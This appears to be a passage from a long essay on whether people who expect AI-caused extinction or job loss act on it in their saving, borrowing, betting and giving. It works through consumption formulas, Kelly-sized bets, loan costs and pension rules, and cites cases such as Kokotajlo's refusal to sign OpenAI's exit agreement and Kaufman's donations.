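g = (r − ρ − h) / γ

Here r is the return on savings after inflation, and γ measures how strongly the person prefers steady spending from year to year. A higher return rewards waiting, so spending rises over time. Impatience and the risk of extinction bring spending forward, so it starts higher and falls. A larger γ keeps spending closer to level.

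Spending in the first year, as a share of lifetime wealth, is about

(r − g) / (1 − e^(−(r − g)T))

where T is the number of years the person plans for if there is no extinction. Lifetime wealth is current savings plus the value today of all future salary. The formulas assume that people can borrow and lend freely at the rate r and have no wish to leave an inheritance.

Insurance can change the result. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* considers a case Yaari also covered, in which people can buy fairly priced annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. The insurer keeps the money of customers who die early, so it can pay survivors a return of r + h. When r + h replaces r in the formula for g, the risk of death cancels out and no longer makes spending fall over time.

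An insurer can't do this for extinction, because its customers would all die together. Extinction would leave nobody to collect, and if humanity survived, there would be no forfeited money to share among the survivors. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* also describes a "negative annuity", in which a person receives $1 now and repays $1/(1 − p) if still alive, where p is the chance of dying first. At p = 50%, the repayment is $2. Caplan's prepaid bets have this form, but few people can find someone to bet with.

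### What the model implies for a 40-year-old

Suppose a 40-year-old has $100,000 in savings, will earn $100,000 a year for the next 30 years and expects to live to 90. Let r and ρ both be 3% and γ be 2. The value today of the salary is

$100,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 30)) / 0.03 ≈ $1.98 million

so lifetime wealth is about $2.08 million. With no risk of extinction, g is zero. The first-year share is 0.03 / (1 − e^(−1.5)), or 3.9%, which comes to about $80,000.

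At a yearly risk of 1%, g is −0.5% and the share rises to 4.2%. At 5%, g is −2.5% and the share is 5.9%. The table gives results for other risks and leaves out taxes.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk over ten years | First-year spending | Saved from first year's salary | Savings at 70, if alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $80,000 | $20,000 | $1.21 million |
| 1% | 10% | $88,000 | $12,000 | $1.09 million |
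| 2.5% | 22% | $100,000 | $0 | $930,000 |
| 5% | 39% | $122,000 | −$22,000 | $700,000 |
| 7% | 50% | $140,000 | −$40,000 | $550,000 |

Hubinger's forecast is a little above the 10% row. Someone who held it would at first spend about $8,000 a year more than someone with no fear of AI. An outsider could not distinguish that from ordinary differences between households. A spouse or an accountant who had seen the household's finances in earlier years might notice it, because the amount saved from salary would fall by 40%.

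Higher forecasts should be much easier to detect from a person's savings. In this example, a person stops saving from their salary once the risk reaches about 22% over ten years. At 39%, they also draw on their existing savings, which fall to about $27,000 after eight years and then recover. At 50%, close to Soares's forecast, they spend the full $100,000 in savings in a little over three years, and the rest of the plan depends on loans that a bank might refuse. Soares's decision to save nothing for retirement is about what the model predicts.

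The savings at age 70 are perhaps the most surprising figures in the table. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at 5% sees a 78% chance of dying in one before retiring, but will still have $700,000 at 70 if they survive. They spend more than their salary for the first eight years and less after that. After 17 years, they spend less than someone of the same age who never feared AI, so an observer comparing their bank statements at that point could easily mistake which of them fears it.

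These figures depend heavily on γ. At a yearly risk of 5%, first-year spending is $169,000 if γ is 1 and $100,000 if γ is 4. The figures depend just as much on impatience, which varies widely between people. Since ρ and h enter the formula only as a sum, how much someone spends doesn't show whether they fear extinction or are just impatient. Changes over time are better evidence. If someone starts spending much more soon after raising their forecast, fear of AI is a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of patience.

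Where people keep their savings is a separate question from how much they save. The blogger jefftk (2024) argues in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* that Americans who avoid retirement accounts because of AI are often making a mistake, partly because they can withdraw the money earlier than they think. Suppose an employer matches a worker's contributions dollar for dollar, and the worker can withdraw early at a 10% penalty. A contribution of $1,000 becomes $2,000, or $1,800 after the penalty, before income tax. Taking the match makes sense even for someone who expects to need the money in two years, though some plans don't allow withdrawals until the worker leaves the company. Contributing just enough to get the full match is therefore very weak evidence of how long someone expects to live.

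### The futures in which people survive

Forecasters who keep saving often say they are planning for the futures in which they are wrong. One person who replied to Annapurna said that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in those futures they have their whole life ahead of them.

This is right about where savings are useful, and it makes a high extinction forecast compatible with a pension.

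But the chance of survival still affects how much to put in. Let s be the chance that the saver is alive at retirement. With r equal to ρ, the extra return on a saved dollar exactly makes up for impatience, so the saver should set money aside until

s × (value of a dollar at retirement) = (value of a dollar now)

If γ is 2, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 divided by the square of spending, so planned spending at retirement is √s times spending now. At s = 100%, the saver plans to spend as much in retirement as today. They plan to spend 71% as much at s = 50%, 45% as much at s = 20%, and 10% as much at s = 1%.

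The reply therefore explains why retirement plans shrink more slowly than the chance of survival, but not why they would stay the same. A person who halves their estimate of s should still cut their planned retirement spending, but by less than half.

The table above assumed the same yearly risk for life. Many forecasters expect a dangerous period followed by safety, because by then people will either have learned to control advanced AI or be dead. If the risk stops after ten years, the 40-year-old's first-year spending rises much less than in the table, because someone who survives those years still has decades to pay for.

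| Chance of extinction within ten years | Spending if the yearly risk continues for life | Spending if the risk ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $88,000 | $84,000 |
| 39% | $122,000 | $98,000 |
| 50% | $140,000 | $106,000 |

So two people who state the same ten-year forecast can have very different saving plans. At 39%, one draws on savings while the other still saves a little. An economist testing either of them would also need to ask what they expect after those ten years.

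The commenter's example is a harder test. Suppose the 40-year-old sees an 80% chance of extinction within two years and no danger afterwards. Their best plan is to spend about $142,000 in the first year, $95,000 in the second and $77,000 a year from then on. Someone with no fear of extinction would spend $80,000 every year. The pessimist can therefore spend much more in the first two years and, if they survive, only about $3,000 a year less afterwards. They would not need a loan, because they would still have about $67,000 in savings after the two years. The commenter is right that the pessimist should plan for the 20% chance of survival, but a good plan still leaves plenty of room for spending now.

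Hedging can't explain the saving of the professor Bloom met either, if he saves like his colleagues. Suppose he expects a 99% chance of extinction within ten years and no risk after that, and has the same finances as the 40-year-old. He should want to spend about $350,000 in the first year, or about $180,000 if γ is 4. No bank would lend him that much for long, but he could at least stop paying into his pension. If he hasn't, he may be giving more to AI safety than he would spend on himself, following habits unrelated to his forecast, or exaggerating.

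### When wages fall and owners of capital gain

So far, workers have usually been able to earn a salary until retirement. Many people who expect AGI think AI will take their jobs well before then, which gives them a strong reason to save more.

Economists use the term precautionary saving for when people who expect to lose income put money aside while they still have it. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* applies the idea to workers who fear losing their jobs to AI. These workers would be expected to plan to save more if they can afford to. The personal finance blog Financial Samurai (2026) similarly argues that savings and ownership matter more if AI lowers wages and eliminates jobs. It has declared a revival of the FIRE movement, whose members save a large part of their income to retire early.

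The effect can easily outweigh fear of extinction, for example if the 40-year-old expects to lose their salary for good after 10 or 16 years instead of 30.

| Years of salary left | First-year spending, no risk of extinction | At a 1% yearly risk | At a 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $80,000 | $88,000 | $122,000 |
| 16 | $53,000 | $58,000 | $81,000 |
| 10 | $37,000 | $41,000 | $57,000 |

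A person who expects 16 more years of salary and a 5% yearly risk of extinction spends almost exactly as much as someone who expects neither extinction nor an early end to their salary. Someone who expects only ten more years of salary and puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 39% still saves $43,000 in the first year, more than twice as much as a colleague who has never thought about AI. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, losing only the last four years of salary is enough to cancel its effect on spending.

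The table assumes that the worker is certain to lose the job and never find another, so it overstates the effect for most people. It also leaves out unemployment benefits and any future basic income. But even a moderate chance of losing many years of pay can offset the extra spending that a 10% extinction forecast justifies, which was only $8,000 a year.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes another motive for saving. In its model, AI takes over work, and richer households end up controlling more of the automated labour. Each household therefore saves more now to get a larger share later, even if it would otherwise prefer to spend more evenly over time. The households cannot all increase their shares. Their savings rates are far higher than in standard models, and probably higher than real people would choose. All households in the model also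 have the same beliefs about when AI will arrive, but someone who expected AGI before their neighbours did would have a head start.

In the other reply to Annapurna, the commenter similarly argued that if a permanent underclass is coming, people who foresee it have a reason to stay out of it, and spending their savings would not help. The commenter also saw no point in rushing through a bucket list unless a superintelligent AI would take away the chance to finish it. This second argument works only if people survive, because extinction would take away that chance.

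Saving is also useful if AI disappoints. In a column carried by Jewish World Review, Allison Schrager considers whether people should save for each of several possible futures. In one, AI is useful but raises productivity only slowly. The data centres lose money, share prices fall and stay low for years, and the government has less tax revenue to pay for pensions and health care. She thinks people would obviously need savings in that case. She agrees with Musk that there is no need to save for retirement if AI kills everyone, but considers that far less likely.

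### Forecasts that leave the direction of change unclear

One argument against saving is that it would be pointless if AI either killed people or made them rich. A LessWrong post, *Rational retirement plans*, proposes planning only for the next 20 years, because dollars kept for longer will return almost nothing. A commenter summarises Mowshowitz's answer, that people should still save because money will be useful in some futures, but asks which futures those are and how likely they are.

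A forecaster can answer these questions with a short table. The third column shows the value of a dollar saved today, relative to its value in a future much like the present. This value depends on how much the dollar has grown and how badly its owner needs it.

| Future at retirement | Probability | Value of a saved dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance that everyone shares | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
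| Much like today | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Wages collapse while owners of capital get rich | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 1.02. A person with these beliefs thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that retirement will resemble the one their pension adviser describes, but values the next saved dollar about as much as someone who is sure it will. Nearly three quarters of that value comes from a future they consider unlikely.

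The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a saved dollar is worth only twice as much after wages collapse, the sum falls to 0.57, which would justify saving considerably less. Raising the chance of extinction from 40% to 70% instead, and halving the other probabilities, lowers the sum to 0.51. The risk of extinction is always a reason to spend more now, but it can be offset by a fairly small chance of becoming poor in a world where other people's investments have soared.

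Even without extinction, a boom can raise or lower how much someone should spend now. If the 40-year-old's salary is secure and savings earn 8% a year instead of 3%, first-year spending falls from $80,000 to $73,000, because each dollar saved buys more later. If the salary will end after ten years, the same rise in returns increases first-year spending from $37,000 to $46,000, because the person can save less and still replace the lost wages. If returns stay at 3% but the salary grows by 5% a year, the person should spend $163,000 in the first year, about $60,000 more than they earn.

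People who put a high probability on extinction have a clear reason to save less only if they do not also fear poverty. Soares is one such person. He told the podcast that he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", so he has little reason to save for a long spell without work. Musk's forecast is also a reason to save less, if he is right that everyone will share in the abundance.

Hendrycks's remark to Wong is harder to interpret. If machines do all the work, a person without savings could live well on a public income or have no income at all, depending on who owns the machines and how governments tax them. Someone who expects full automation but is unsure about the taxes could sensibly save either more or less than before, so no one could tell from their pension statement alone whether they expect AGI.

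## Risk aversion and limits on borrowing

Caplan remarked that no AI doomer he had met claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and added that people who took their own pessimism seriously "obviously would so borrow". Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example that supports him. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and she can borrow at no interest. If she borrows $10, she expects to repay $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be left to repay the loan. Given these beliefs, a small loan is attractive at any interest rate below 100%.

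That is a reason to borrow something, but not necessarily a lot. Say she earns $90,000 this year, will earn the same next year if she is alive, and must repay the loan then. Suppose also that her utility is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her. An extra dollar is then worth 1 divided by what she spends, so she should borrow an amount B until

1 / (90,000 + B) = 0.5 / (90,000 − B)

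which gives B = $30,000. She spends $120,000 this year and, if she survives, $60,000 next year. With a 10% chance of extinction, she would borrow only about $4,700. She could sensibly borrow more if she had decades to repay, but only if a lender would give her decades.

### How much to stake on a favourable bet

A reader of Caplan's post could not understand why pessimists weren't betting him much more money. Risk aversion is part of the answer, and with logarithmic utility it is possible to calculate how large a stake should be. Let p be the bettor's credence, b the dollars won for each dollar staked, and f the fraction of wealth staked. If a dollar is worth the same in every future apart from its effect on total wealth, the bettor should choose f to maximise

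p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Raising the stake helps until the gain from one more dollar if the bet wins equals the loss from one more dollar if it fails:

p × b / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p) / b

This is the Kelly formula, which John Kelly worked out at Bell Labs in the 1950s. Karnofsky's bet with Caplan paid five dollars for each dollar staked, so b is 5. Someone who gave his side a 20% chance should stake 0.20 − 0.80/5, or 4% of their wealth. The stake rises to 10% at a 25% chance and 40% at a 50% chance. Karnofsky's $1,000 would be the right stake for someone with $100,000 and a credence of 17.5%, or someone with $25,000 and a credence of 20%. An observer who knows the stake but not the bettor's wealth can't tell these two people apart.

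The stakes are smaller still for bets on rare events. Take the one-year put from the section on short positions, which costs $8.50 a share and pays $153 if the market halves. Suppose for simplicity that it pays nothing otherwise. The put returns 18 times its cost, so a buyer breaks even if the chance of a halving is 5.6%. The 40-year-old from the previous section has $100,000 in savings, which she keeps in the bank, and thinks AI and everything else together make the chance 8%. That is a serious disagreement with the market, since it amounts to a 57% chance of at least one such crash in ten years. But the formula gives

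f = 0.08 − 0.92 / 17 ≈ 0.026

so she should spend about $2,600. If she spent $10,000, the top of Cowen's range, she would be worse off on her own forecast than if she bought no puts at all. The risk would be as bad for her as losing about $1,700 for certain.

Many people are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, on the same scale where a moderate investor had a risk aversion of 3. The last column of the table gives the sure gain that she would value as much as the chance to buy the puts.

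| Her risk aversion | Best amount to spend on puts | Equivalent sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,600 | $510 |
| 3 | $770 | $160 |
| 10 | $220 | $46 |

However cautious a forecaster is, she should put at least a small amount into any bet with a positive expected return. A tiny stake barely changes her wealth, so she values a dollar won almost exactly as much as a dollar lost. Risk aversion can therefore explain why her positions are modest, but it is a poor explanation for having none.

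Risk aversion is a better explanation when combined with small practical obstacles. Options on the fund come in contracts of 100 shares, so the smallest purchase of this put costs $850. With a risk aversion of 10, she would rather buy no put than a whole contract. She could buy a cheaper put that pays only in a deeper crash, but a gain worth $46 may not persuade her to spend an evening learning how options work.

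The calculation also depends on what counts as wealth. If she includes her future salary, she has about $2.08 million, and 2.6% of that is $54,000, more than half her savings. A young person with a secure job could lose that much and still have most of their lifetime wealth, so risk aversion is a weaker excuse for them than it would be if they had only their savings. But future salary can make up for a loss only if they can count on receiving it and can spend some of it early. Someone who expects AI to take their job can't count on it.

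### The cost of being wrong

A pessimist who borrows and is wrong about AI has to repay the debt during years they did not plan for. If the 40-year-old borrows $170,000 for 30 years at 7.21% and spends it before she is 45, she will owe about $1,155 a month until she is 70, when she may have little prospect of earning more.

She may also be right about the danger but wrong about the date. The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of a forecaster who bets on collapse between 2028 and 2030. The economy booms in those years, so the forecaster loses the bet, and then a rogue AI causes the collapse in 2032.

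Bad timing is especially dangerous for people who borrow against shares. *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, explains that a broker can lend a customer up to half the price of a share purchase. After that, the customer's stake must generally stay above 25% of the shares' value, and many brokers require 30% or 40%. If the stake falls below the limit, the broker issues a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities.

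Suppose a man has set aside $100,000 for shares. He spends $50,000 of it on other things and borrows $50,000 from his broker, so he can still buy $100,000 of shares. If the broker requires his own stake to be at least 40% of their value, he faces a margin call once the shares fall by 17%. If they fall by 40%, to $60,000, his stake is only $10,000. Unless he adds money, the broker must sell $35,000 of shares to restore the ratio. If prices then recover completely, his remaining shares are worth about $41,700 and he still owes $15,000, so he has lost almost half of the $50,000 he put in. FINRA's *2264. Margin Disclosure Statement*, a warning that brokers have to give their customers, adds that the broker may sell without contacting the customer, choose which holdings to sell and raise its requirements without notice. If the sale does not cover the loan, the customer owes the rest.

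Shorting long-term government bonds, a bet that real interest rates will rise, has the same problem. Chow and colleagues recommend this trade to people who expect AGI soon, and report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about making it. If the price of a long-term bond fund moves 20% for each percentage-point change in rates, a short seller would gain about 60% from a three-point rise and lose about 20% from a one-point fall. Chow and colleagues warn that rates might fall before they rise, and that the investor might be unable to keep the position open until they rise.

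Dependants are another reason for caution. If parents borrow because they expect everyone to die soon, and everyone lives, their children may have to do without help because of a forecast they never made. *You can't really bet on doom* describes an imaginary 18th-birthday card that apologises for the lack of a present and expresses surprise that the family has survived so long. A parent may reasonably take more risk with a holiday fund than with a child's university fees.

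Doubt about one's own forecast is a less straightforward excuse. A person's credence should already include that doubt, so someone who really puts extinction at 50% can't justify acting as though it were 20% by saying they might be wrong. But some forecasters state the number their own reasoning gives, before accounting for informed people who disagree. Chow and colleagues make a related distinction between an inside view, built from a detailed model of how AI will develop, and the outside view that market prices provide.

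The 40-year-old could average her own 8% with the market's 5.6%. This would lower her credence to 6.8% and halve her stake under the Kelly formula to about $1,300. This is a sensible way to decide, but if she told an audience the chance was 8%, she gave them a number she would not act on. A forecaster who makes this defence should also publish the lower number.

### What borrowing costs in 2026

Even a bold pessimist should refuse a loan that is too expensive. Someone who borrows a dollar for a year repays 1 + i if they are alive, where i is the interest rate. Suppose inflation is 3%, the borrower's yearly impatience is also 3%, and their income and spending would otherwise stay level. If h is the yearly risk of extinction, they break even when

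(1 − h) × (1 + i) = 1.03 × 1.03

The table applies this to American interest rates. The mortgage rate comes from the Associated Press's *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%* (2026), and the others are August averages from the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* (2026).

| Loan | Interest rate | Yearly risk of extinction needed | The same risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
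| 30-year mortgage | 7.21% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Five-year loan for a new car | 7.54% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Two-year personal loan | 11.90% | 5.2% | 41% |
| Credit card balance | 22.36% | 13.3% | 76% |

Hubinger's forecast, a little above 10% over ten years, would barely justify a larger mortgage. Soares's would justify a personal loan but not a credit card balance. Of the forecasters discussed so far, Colbourn and the professor who told Bloom 99% should most clearly be willing to borrow at almost any ordinary rate. All of them should spend their savings before taking out an expensive loan, because they would give up less interest on the savings than they would pay on the loan.

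The length of the loan matters as much as the rate. A person who borrows $10,000 for two years at 11.9% pays back about $470 a month, starting almost immediately. If the world ends in 2032, they will already have repaid the whole loan by the end of 2028. The borrower gains from extinction only if they can keep replacing old loans with new ones. A 30-year mortgage suits a pessimist much better, because after ten years the borrower still owes 86% of the original sum.

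High rates are a weaker excuse for people who have long held their forecast. ABC News' *Average US 30-year mortgage rate eases to 7.21%* (2026) puts the average at 6.23% a year earlier and notes that rates began to climb from their pandemic-era lows in 2022. Anyone who expected extinction by the mid-2030s before that climb could have locked in a much cheaper loan.

### Salary, home and pension

A salary helps people borrow, but lenders often limit debt payments to a share of it. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from banks, sets rules that many lenders follow. For loans that a person reviews by hand, Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2022) limited a borrower's total debt payments to 36% of stable monthly income, or up to 45% for borrowers who met further conditions such as a high enough credit score. Someone earning $100,000 a year could make debt payments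 of up to $3,000 a month, or up to $3,750 if they met those conditions. People without a stable income may not get a loan at all, as Colbourn found when he looked for one.

A home is the best collateral most people have. Owners can replace their mortgage with a larger one and keep the difference in cash, but Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Matrix* (2026) limits the new loan to 80% of the value of a single-family main home. Fannie Mae's *Cash-Out Refinance Transactions* normally requires at least one borrower to have been on the title for six months. An owner who owes $150,000 on a $400,000 house can borrow $320,000, repay the old loan and keep $170,000 before fees. The new payment of about $2,170 a month fits within the 36% limit if she earns $100,000 and has few other debts, though property tax and insurance also count toward the limit.

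The advertised rate can understate what this costs her. If her old mortgage charged 3%, she also loses that rate on the $150,000 she already owed. Her interest rises by about $18,600 in the first year, which is 10.9% of the cash she receives. By the calculation in the table, she would need to put the ten-year risk of extinction at about 36%, rather than 10%, to justify borrowing. She could instead keep the old mortgage and take out a separate home equity loan, which *Home equity loan and HELOC rates* (Hostetler, 2026) describes as comparatively cheap, but tenants can't borrow in either of these ways.

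Pension money is harder to reach before retirement. The IRS, the American tax authority, generally takes an additional 10% of withdrawals made before age 59½, on top of income tax. A worker can avoid the extra tax if a doctor certifies a terminal illness, but there is no exception for people who expect AGI to kill everyone. Other exceptions include one emergency withdrawal of up to $1,000 a year and a series of roughly equal payments, which might suit someone willing to withdraw the money gradually.

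The penalty is less of a deterrent than it sounds. Suppose the 40-year-old would pay income tax at 22% now or later, and her investments earn just enough to compensate her for waiting. For each dollar in the account, she can have 68 cents now or 78 cents at 59½ if she is alive, so she does better to withdraw if she thinks the chance of extinction before that age is above about 13%. If a large withdrawal pushes her tax rate up to 32%, she keeps only 58 cents now, and the threshold rises to about 26%. Many people with short timelines give higher probabilities than that, so taxes and the penalty do not explain why they leave their pensions untouched, though a plan that blocks withdrawals might.

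Workers can instead borrow from the plan if it offers loans. The IRS generally limits these loans to half of the money the worker is entitled to keep or $50,000, whichever is less. The worker must make payments at least every quarter and usually repay everything within five years. A worker who leaves the job may have to repay the whole balance at once, so people who expect AI to take their jobs could owe the full amount just when their salary stops.

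### Future earnings and private shares

Most young people's largest asset is their future salary, which they can't use as collateral. The 40-year-old's future salary makes up $1.98 million of her $2.08 million in lifetime wealth. A bank will look at her payslip before it lends to her, but it won't lend her anything close to $1.98 million against that salary. She might quit, fall ill, choose easier work or declare bankruptcy. If she stopped paying, the bank couldn't sell her future work as it could sell a house, and no court would force her to keep working to repay the loan.

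Student loans are the main exception. Americans owed about $1.88 trillion on them in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve, and many borrowers had little to borrow against except what they might later earn. But these loans are for education, and governments provide or guarantee most of them because private lenders would not offer the same terms.

A forecaster who expects both extinction and a boom is in an even more difficult position. Under the model in the previous section, someone whose salary would grow by 5% a year should spend $163,000 in the first year, but a bank that does not expect the boom will not lend against those raises. If the bank did expect it, it might worry that AI would eliminate the job.

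Employees of private AI companies can be rich on paper and still have trouble raising cash. Suppose a researcher earns $200,000 a year and holds shares with an estimated value of $3 million. The shares don't trade on a public exchange, and the company may forbid transfers except in sales it arranges. A bank would also have trouble selling the shares, so it may lend little against them or charge a high rate. An outsider who knows about the $3 million may expect someone who fears extinction to spend lavishly, but the researcher may have little more than the salary to spend.

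If the company later offers to buy some of the shares, the researcher's decision is more informative. Someone who expects extinction soon has a reason to sell and use the money, while someone who expects a boom first has a reason to wait. But a person with no opinion about AI might also sell to avoid having all their wealth in one company.

### Changes that need no lender

Limits on borrowing stop people from spending money they don't have, but people can still save less. In the previous section's example, even a person who put the probability of extinction at 50% over ten years could follow the best plan for three years before needing a loan. Someone who put it lower might never need one. Either of them could at least reduce any voluntary pension contributions above the amount needed to get an employer's full match.

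Homeowners can also repay their mortgages more slowly. The Associated Press gives the average rate on a 15-year mortgage as 6.5%. On a loan of $300,000, the payment would be about $2,610 a month, compared with $2,040 on the 30-year loan. Choosing the longer loan leaves about $575 more a month to spend. After ten years the borrower owes about $125,000 more, but this extra debt would not matter if everyone had died by then. Those who already have a 30-year mortgage can stop making extra payments. Each extra dollar they repay earns them about 4% a year after 3% inflation, but someone with a 50% ten-year forecast and ordinary impatience should want about 10%.

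A person who owns shares and expects AI to cause a crash that people will survive can also afford a small put. The $1.70 put with a fixed price at half the market's level costs $170 for a contract of 100 shares, which most people with a brokerage account can afford. Not owning one is weak evidence of what someone believes if they have never traded options or think an AI disaster would come without warning.

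Continuing to overpay a mortgage is harder to explain. Suppose a man says there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and that he isn't worried about losing his job. He still makes voluntary pension contributions that his employer doesn't match and pays off his mortgage ahead of schedule, just as he did before he became afraid of AI. Limits on borrowing can't explain this, because he could stop these payments without taking out a loan. Risk aversion could justify a large reserve in case he survives, but not the same reserve he wanted when he thought survival was certain.

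## Giving money away instead of spending it

Caplan expects a sincere pessimist to borrow money and enjoy the final years, but many people who fear AI would rather use their money to prevent the disaster. If they think it can still be avoided, they may give to AI safety groups, take lower-paid work or turn down money that would stop them from speaking out.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that people with short timelines donate much of the money they no longer put into a pension while it can still make a difference. Others have suggested spending it on a bucket list, but the post argues that the things on the list will become easier and cheaper if AI turns out well. This argument is weaker for someone who puts extinction at 90%, because by their own estimate they probably won't live to do those things later. To donate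 the money instead, they would have to care more about a small chance of saving everyone than about their own last years.

### Kokotajlo's shares in OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who once took $1,000 in a prepaid bet on AGI, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years as a governance researcher. The company's exit papers included a promise not to criticise it, and staff who didn't sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. A New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted that June, valued his shares at about $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put them at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo wrote that the shares probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

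In the end he kept the shares. After journalists exposed the policy in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back vested shares and never would, according to Quartz, and that it would drop the clause. His refusal is still evidence, because he decided when he thought he might lose the money. Anyone who refuses such a clause now risks much less.

In April 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that his timelines had been one factor. He thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have afterward. He also said his family already had plenty of money, so losing the shares would have made basically no difference to their well-being.

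His forecast made giving up the shares a smaller sacrifice. In 2024 he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. If he had planned to keep the shares until after AGI, and money would be useless after a catastrophe, $1.7 million was worth as much to him as $510,000 would be to someone who expected no catastrophe. That is still more than 40 times the sum in Grilo's bet with Colbourn.

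How much he expected to lose also depended on whether he believed the threat. He heard the argument that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because it would never sue. If he thought there was a 50% chance of losing the shares, his expected loss was $850,000.

Very few people would risk so much over a danger they had made up, but Kokotajlo's refusal doesn't show how likely he thought AGI by 2027 was. He refused so that he would be free to criticise OpenAI, and someone who thought the company reckless could have wanted that freedom while giving AGI by 2027 a 10% chance, rather than the 50% he gave at the time.

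Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar choice slightly earlier. He had been at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested shares, but the company offered to let him keep some if he signed. He refused and, as Kokotajlo understood it, actually lost them. Aschenbrenner later founded the AI hedge fund Situational Awareness, so he probably didn't think money was about to become useless.

### Kaufman's donations and his change of job

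Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they gave $142,488, or 81% of their adjusted gross income, and took $72,000 out of savings to do it. Kaufman explains in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) that he thinks this is a critical period for keeping very powerful AI from being disastrous. He also expects people who got rich in the AI boom to start giving soon, and thinks donations made now can prepare organisations to use that money well.

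Like others with short timelines, he thinks long-term savings will be of little use if AI goes very badly or makes everyone rich. Savings would improve his family's lives only if AI turns out not to matter much, which he considers less and less likely.

He puts the chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%, made up of 10% for disaster, 10% for a very good outcome and 35% for something strange in between. He tells readers not to put much weight on these numbers. Still, anyone trying to infer his extinction forecast from the 81% would probably guess far too high.

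The increase from half to 81% is better evidence of urgency than the size of the gifts, because the couple were already very generous before the AI boom. They could also afford the increase, since their net worth rose 18% after inflation that year, mainly because of shares in their retirement accounts, and they would have about $1 million left after paying off their house. In 2025 they still paid $51,564 into those accounts, but Kaufman now thinks they should stop and donate the money. One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, pointed out that people whose wealth grows while they give away 80% of their income are close to being able to retire. On that view, it would be sensible for them to stop paying into retirement accounts whether or not they expected AGI soon. Another commenter had brought forward so many donations that they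 had very little left in liquid assets, a greater personal risk than Kaufman took.

Donation figures also omit the pay that people give up. Until mid-2022 Kaufman worked at a big technology company so that he could earn and donate more. He then moved to a nonprofit, where he is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He thinks this work has become more urgent because AI can increasingly replace the advice of expert virologists. His 2022 accounts show donations of $440,004 in today's money, about three times the 2025 figure, so judging by donations alone, he would seem to have become less worried. For a while he also accepted a reduced salary, which helped his employer but didn't count as a donation.

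Taking a lower salary is hard to interpret too, since people also do it for more interesting work or better colleagues. And a safety researcher who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company may be just as worried as Kaufman but get a large raise.

### When to give

A donor who expects AGI soon can give now, or invest and give more later. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* proposes investing for as long as the investments grow faster than the expected usefulness of a donation falls.

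Let A be the good that a dollar does today, and B the good that a dollar would do in t years if people are alive and can still affect the outcome. Let s be the chance of that, and r the yearly return after inflation. The donor should give now if

A > s × (1 + r)^t × B

Suppose a woman has $100,000 to give and can earn 10% a year. After five years she would have $161,000. She sees a 20% chance of extinction in that time, so the chance of survival, s, is 80%. If a dollar will do as much good then as now, waiting is worth the same as giving 0.8 × 161,000, or about $129,000, today, and she should wait. If a later dollar will do only half as much good, waiting is worth about $64,000, and she should give now.

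| Good a dollar does in five years, compared with today | Risk of extinction within five years above which she should give now |
|---|---|
| Half as much | She should give now even at zero risk |
| The same | 38% |
| Twice as much | 69% |
| Five times as much | 88% |

People who don't fear extinction at all can have good reason to give their money away quickly, for example if they expect much richer donors to arrive soon. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within five years at 60% should still keep the money invested if they expect a later dollar to do twice as much good.

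People with short timelines disagree about which row of the table is right. Colbourn, who had Grilo's €10,000 sent to PauseAI, thought money given in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much given in 2028. William MacAskill has argued that large donors should mostly invest now and give when AI is advancing very fast, because they could then pay AI systems to do much of the work. In a draft, he suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029.

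Critics who had read the draft preferred a figure between 30% and 50%. They argued that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so a donor who invests in AI will not get ahead of them. In their example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits and AI investments grow tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but other donors will be giving $1 trillion a year. They also feared that by then humans would have lost much of their influence over events. MacAskill favours some early spending, especially on things that help donors give well later. But a donor who follows his advice will have given away very little by 2029, and a challenger could easily mistake this for a lack of belief that AGI is near.

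### Pledges by founders and employees

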